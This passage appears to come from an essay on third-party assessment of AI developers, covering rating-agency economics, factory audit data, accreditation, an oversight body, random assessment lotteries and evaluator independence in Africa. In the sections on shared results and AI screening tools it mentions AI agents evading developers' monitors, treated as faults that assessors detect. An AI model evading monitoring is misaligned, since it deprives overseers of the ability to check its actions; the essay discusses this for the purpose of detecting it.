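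In the model, a company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency gets a private signal of the investment's quality, usually a correct one, and proposes a rating. The company pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while the rest understand the agency's motives. If the investment defaults and the agency turns out to have lied, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

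An agency that receives a bad signal about an investment earns its fee only if it calls the investment good. As in the earlier condition for honest reporting, it will lie if the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from being exposed. The lie is exposed only if the investment really is bad and defaults. The model predicts that agencies will inflate ratings more for clients that bring a lot of business, and more in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting.

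Competition does harm in this model even if every agency is honest. If each signal is right 90% of the time, a single agency gives a bad investment a good rating 10% of the time. If the company can ask two agencies and publish only the ratings it likes, a bad investment gets at least one good rating 19% of the time. When the two agencies disagree, their signals cancel out and the investment is again as likely to be bad as good, but a trusting investor sees only the good rating and thinks the investment is 90% likely to be good. Bolton and colleagues therefore find that two honest agencies serve the market worse than one, although two ratings contain more information.

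They also find an exception, which is that two honest agencies do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. But the exception disappears when they extend the model to a second period, so that an agency's reputation is worth its future profits. The same condition then determines whether agencies are honest, with one agency or two. These results all depend on there being enough trusting investors to make shopping for ratings profitable.

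The evidence from real markets is suggestive. Bolton and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. In a 2009 draft, Bolton and colleagues also show that the share of subprime mortgage deals rated by only two of the three big agencies rose substantially after 2005. They don't consider this conclusive, but it is what one would expect if sellers were dropping the harshest agency.

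The comparison with AI is imperfect because some assessors, like METR, take no fee, and specialists read most of the reports. Customers choosing a product are probably more trusting than specialists. A faulty system that had a 49% chance of passing at least one of three secret assessments would have an 89% chance if there were ten.

A monopoly would be a bad answer because it brings back the shared blind spot. Bolton and colleagues recommend paying rating agencies in advance and automatically disclosing every rating. Advance payment removes an agency's reason to inflate a rating, and disclosure prevents a company and an agency from agreeing to hide a bad one. An agency paid in advance may stop working hard, so they also want someone to oversee its methods.

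AI developers and assessors could copy the disclosure rule by contract. They would announce each assessment in a public register before it starts, giving its subject and the date the report is due. Readers would then notice if a report never appeared. A developer could still sound out assessors informally before signing anything, a problem that Bolton and colleagues also expect with ratings.

### What 16,795 factory audits show

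The model doesn't show how large these effects are in practice. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, measures some of them using records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, mainly for brands that bought from the factories. Its auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid minimum wages and blocked exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

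| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Each extra training course of the best-trained auditor | 0.14 more |
| An auditor had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |
| The team had both men and women, not only men | 7% more |

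Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so the results don't just reflect better factories attracting milder auditors. The company also assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. The evidence on payment is weaker because nobody assigned who paid at random. Buyers usually decided, although interviews gave no sign that they based the decision on a factory's record. The study also counts only the faults auditors wrote down, so it can't separate faults the auditors missed from faults they left out.

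*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that audited organisations shouldn't pay their auditors and that auditors should rotate. The case for rotation is weaker in AI because a returning team already knows how a developer's logs work, and a newcomer still learning them could easily miss more than 4% of the faults. The study counts a team as returning if even one member had been there before, so it can't show whether replacing half the team would be enough.

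The result on training may be the most useful. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. The difference associated with who paid was smaller, at 0.6 violations.

### Standards, accreditation and an overseer

Common standards make reports comparable and make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable opinion, but a written standard may change little. Short and colleagues found no evidence that auditors recorded more or fewer violations when they followed an outside body's protocol, although only 751 of the audits did so. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors can satisfy a rigid standard by ticking boxes, while a loose one leaves developers free to shop around. They would keep the goals of an assessment fixed and let the methods change with the technology.

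They also propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist certificates in subjects like biosecurity and alignment. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work. The factory study suggests that the programme should teach and test job-specific skills, such as finding planted faults in logs, rather than rely on degrees.

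Accreditation can also keep new firms out of a market. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission created a category for rating agencies whose ratings regulators would recognise. Seven firms had the status at first, mergers reduced them to three, and the commission admitted no new agency until 2003. An AI programme could avoid this by admitting any assessor that finds enough planted faults, even one that has never had a client.

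Someone then has to check the accredited assessors. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. The nonprofit would set standards, inspect assessors' work and withdraw accreditation. A government would approve its standards, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

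The overseer could have a second team repeat some assessments from scratch to learn how often two assessors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion, which nobody currently knows. Repeating three of the 30 assessments in the staffing example would take 72 person-months, or about nine people at 70%.

An overseer can fine assessors only if a law gives it that power. Until such a law exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of audit quality, with public reports at least every quarter. A private overseer could already publish a list of assessors it trusts, but a developer would lose little by hiring an unlisted assessor unless customers or insurers consulted the list.

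The threat of lawsuits may also slow the field's growth by leading assessors to refuse the riskiest systems, where assessment would be most valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour for assessors who follow best practice, but not blanket immunity, which would leave nobody liable for a failure.

### Tiers by risk and shared results

Not every developer needs three full assessments a year. Suppose the three developers with the most capable models get all three assessments, while the other seven each get one short check of six person-months. The total falls from 720 person-months to 258, which takes about 31 people instead of 86.

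The saving depends on putting developers in the right tier, which is hard if a developer's own tests understate what its model can do. An assessor could guard against this by choosing one of the seven at random each year for a full assessment. This would add 24 person-months and bring the staff to about 34.

Sharing results can save assessors from having to discover the same fault repeatedly. An assessor that has learned how agents evade one developer's monitor can try the same method at its other clients, but it usually may not tell them where it learned the method. The contract could let it send a short warning to all developers once the first developer has fixed the fault. With so few developers, rivals may guess which one had the fault, so the assessor could hold warnings and send several together.

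### AI tools for routine checks

Software can screen far more text than people can read. Suppose an assessor has a million transcripts of agents at work, 100 of which contain a real attempt to evade monitoring. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 42 years. A tool that flags 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones would leave 10,089 transcripts to read, which would take about 21 weeks.

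The tool still misses ten of the 100 attempts. A random sample of what it didn't flag is unlikely to reveal them, so planted cases are a better way to measure its detection rate.

Automated judges can also fail on particular kinds of material. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that when public institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents in 2025, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If every assessor uses the same tool, they can all miss the same problems, just as a single assessor would.

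AI could help with the 45 pairs of rivals too. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to summarise material too sensitive for an assessor to see directly. Choosing the model is difficult, because OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let Anthropic's Claude read its training code. A model with public weights could run on the developer's own computers, as long as the assessor can check that nobody has altered it.

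### Random selection

If assessors can't examine every developer, they can draw a few by lot. A developer that cares only about money will be deterred from cutting a corner if

a × d × R ≥ G,

where a is the chance that an assessor examines it, d is the detection rate, R is what the developer loses in reputation if the assessor reports the fault, and G is what it gains by cutting the corner. With three full assessments a year for ten developers, a is 30%. If d is 60% and R is $50 million, the lottery deters any shortcut worth less than $9 million. A fixed rota with the same number of assessments works less well, because a developer that knows its turn is two years away has nothing to fear this year.

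The condition changes if a developer can refuse assessment after the lottery selects it. If refusing costs N, a developer with something to hide will pick whichever costs less, refusing or being assessed, so the left side becomes a × (the smaller of d × R and N). If refusing costs only $5 million, the lottery deters shortcuts worth up to $1.5 million.

Developers could make refusal more expensive by joining the lottery in advance and letting the organiser announce each result before contacting the company. Readers would also have to treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to do the same when a company withholds access without good reason, as auditors do in finance. If a refusal did as much damage as a proven fault, it would cost the developer $50 million. Even a guilty developer would then prefer to be assessed, because its expected loss would be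 $30 million.

The lottery doesn't help if R is small. A start-up with $1 million of reputation to lose won't give up a $2 million shortcut, even if an assessor examines it every year and finds everything. Companies that sell little to outsiders may not have much to lose either. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritise releasing products. For the largest developers, G may be too large, since reaching the market months before a rival could be worth billions. The lottery is therefore best at preventing modest shortcuts, like skipping a test or leaving a broken monitor unfixed until next quarter.

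### Small developers and open models

An assessment requires much the same contract, record index and staff time for a small developer as for a large one. In the earlier cost example, a first assessment added $900,000, which would be 18% of revenue for a company with $5 million in sales. But many small companies build on someone else's model. An assessor could reuse an existing report on that model and examine only what the company changed, if the report is detailed enough and the changes haven't undone the original safeguards.

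Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the developer can't refuse assessors access, limit their queries or punish a critic by switching off an account. The developer also gains less by shopping for a lenient assessor, because another assessor can test the same model and contradict the report. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies when someone finds a fault, so an assessment before release is especially valuable. Assessors also can't learn from the weights how the developer uses its models internally.

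Brundage and colleagues name China as the main example of a country that builds a significant number of frontier systems but lags in third-party assessment. Outsiders can test the models that Chinese developers publish, but learn little about the companies' internal practices from these tests.

### Countries without assessors

A country can take part in assessments without being able to conduct one. Adan and colleagues separate control over the design of a test from control over the computers, data, money and model access needed to run it. They call these design authority and infrastructure authority. (Neither gives the evaluator any governance authority over the developer.) The combinations lead to four situations:

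| Situation | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | African hospitals that supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The local team | Others, or nobody | Uhura, a test in African languages that ran on credits from OpenAI |
| Constrained independence | The local team | The local team, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda, with a foundation grant |
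| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in a joint test |

Adan and colleagues applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two reached a high level of independence, and both controlled the design as well as the resources. Teams that controlled only the design never got beyond partial independence. That is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. None of the twelve documented a permanent facility with its own computers, staff and several years of funding.

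A lack of money doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the Barcelona study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. The public record doesn't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests, though Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 test of agents. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run one, and a report may leave out work that a participant did.

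Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint test to lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and to have direct access to models under written terms that last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build. These conditions would let Kenya decide which risks to test for, but they would also require more negotiations. Ten institutes that each negotiated with ten developers would need 100 agreements, while one lead institute would need only ten. A standard agreement that each developer signs once for the whole network would avoid most of these negotiations, though developers might then offer only as much access as they would trust every member to have.

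A new institute can meanwhile practise on open-weight models. SAfriSenti, the other project with high independence, tested how well language models recognise sentiment in African languages. The South African team used university hardware, rented cloud computers and volunteers, and had no outside funding. The team needed no developer's permission to start, though testing a model for dangerous capabilities would take more computing and much tighter security.
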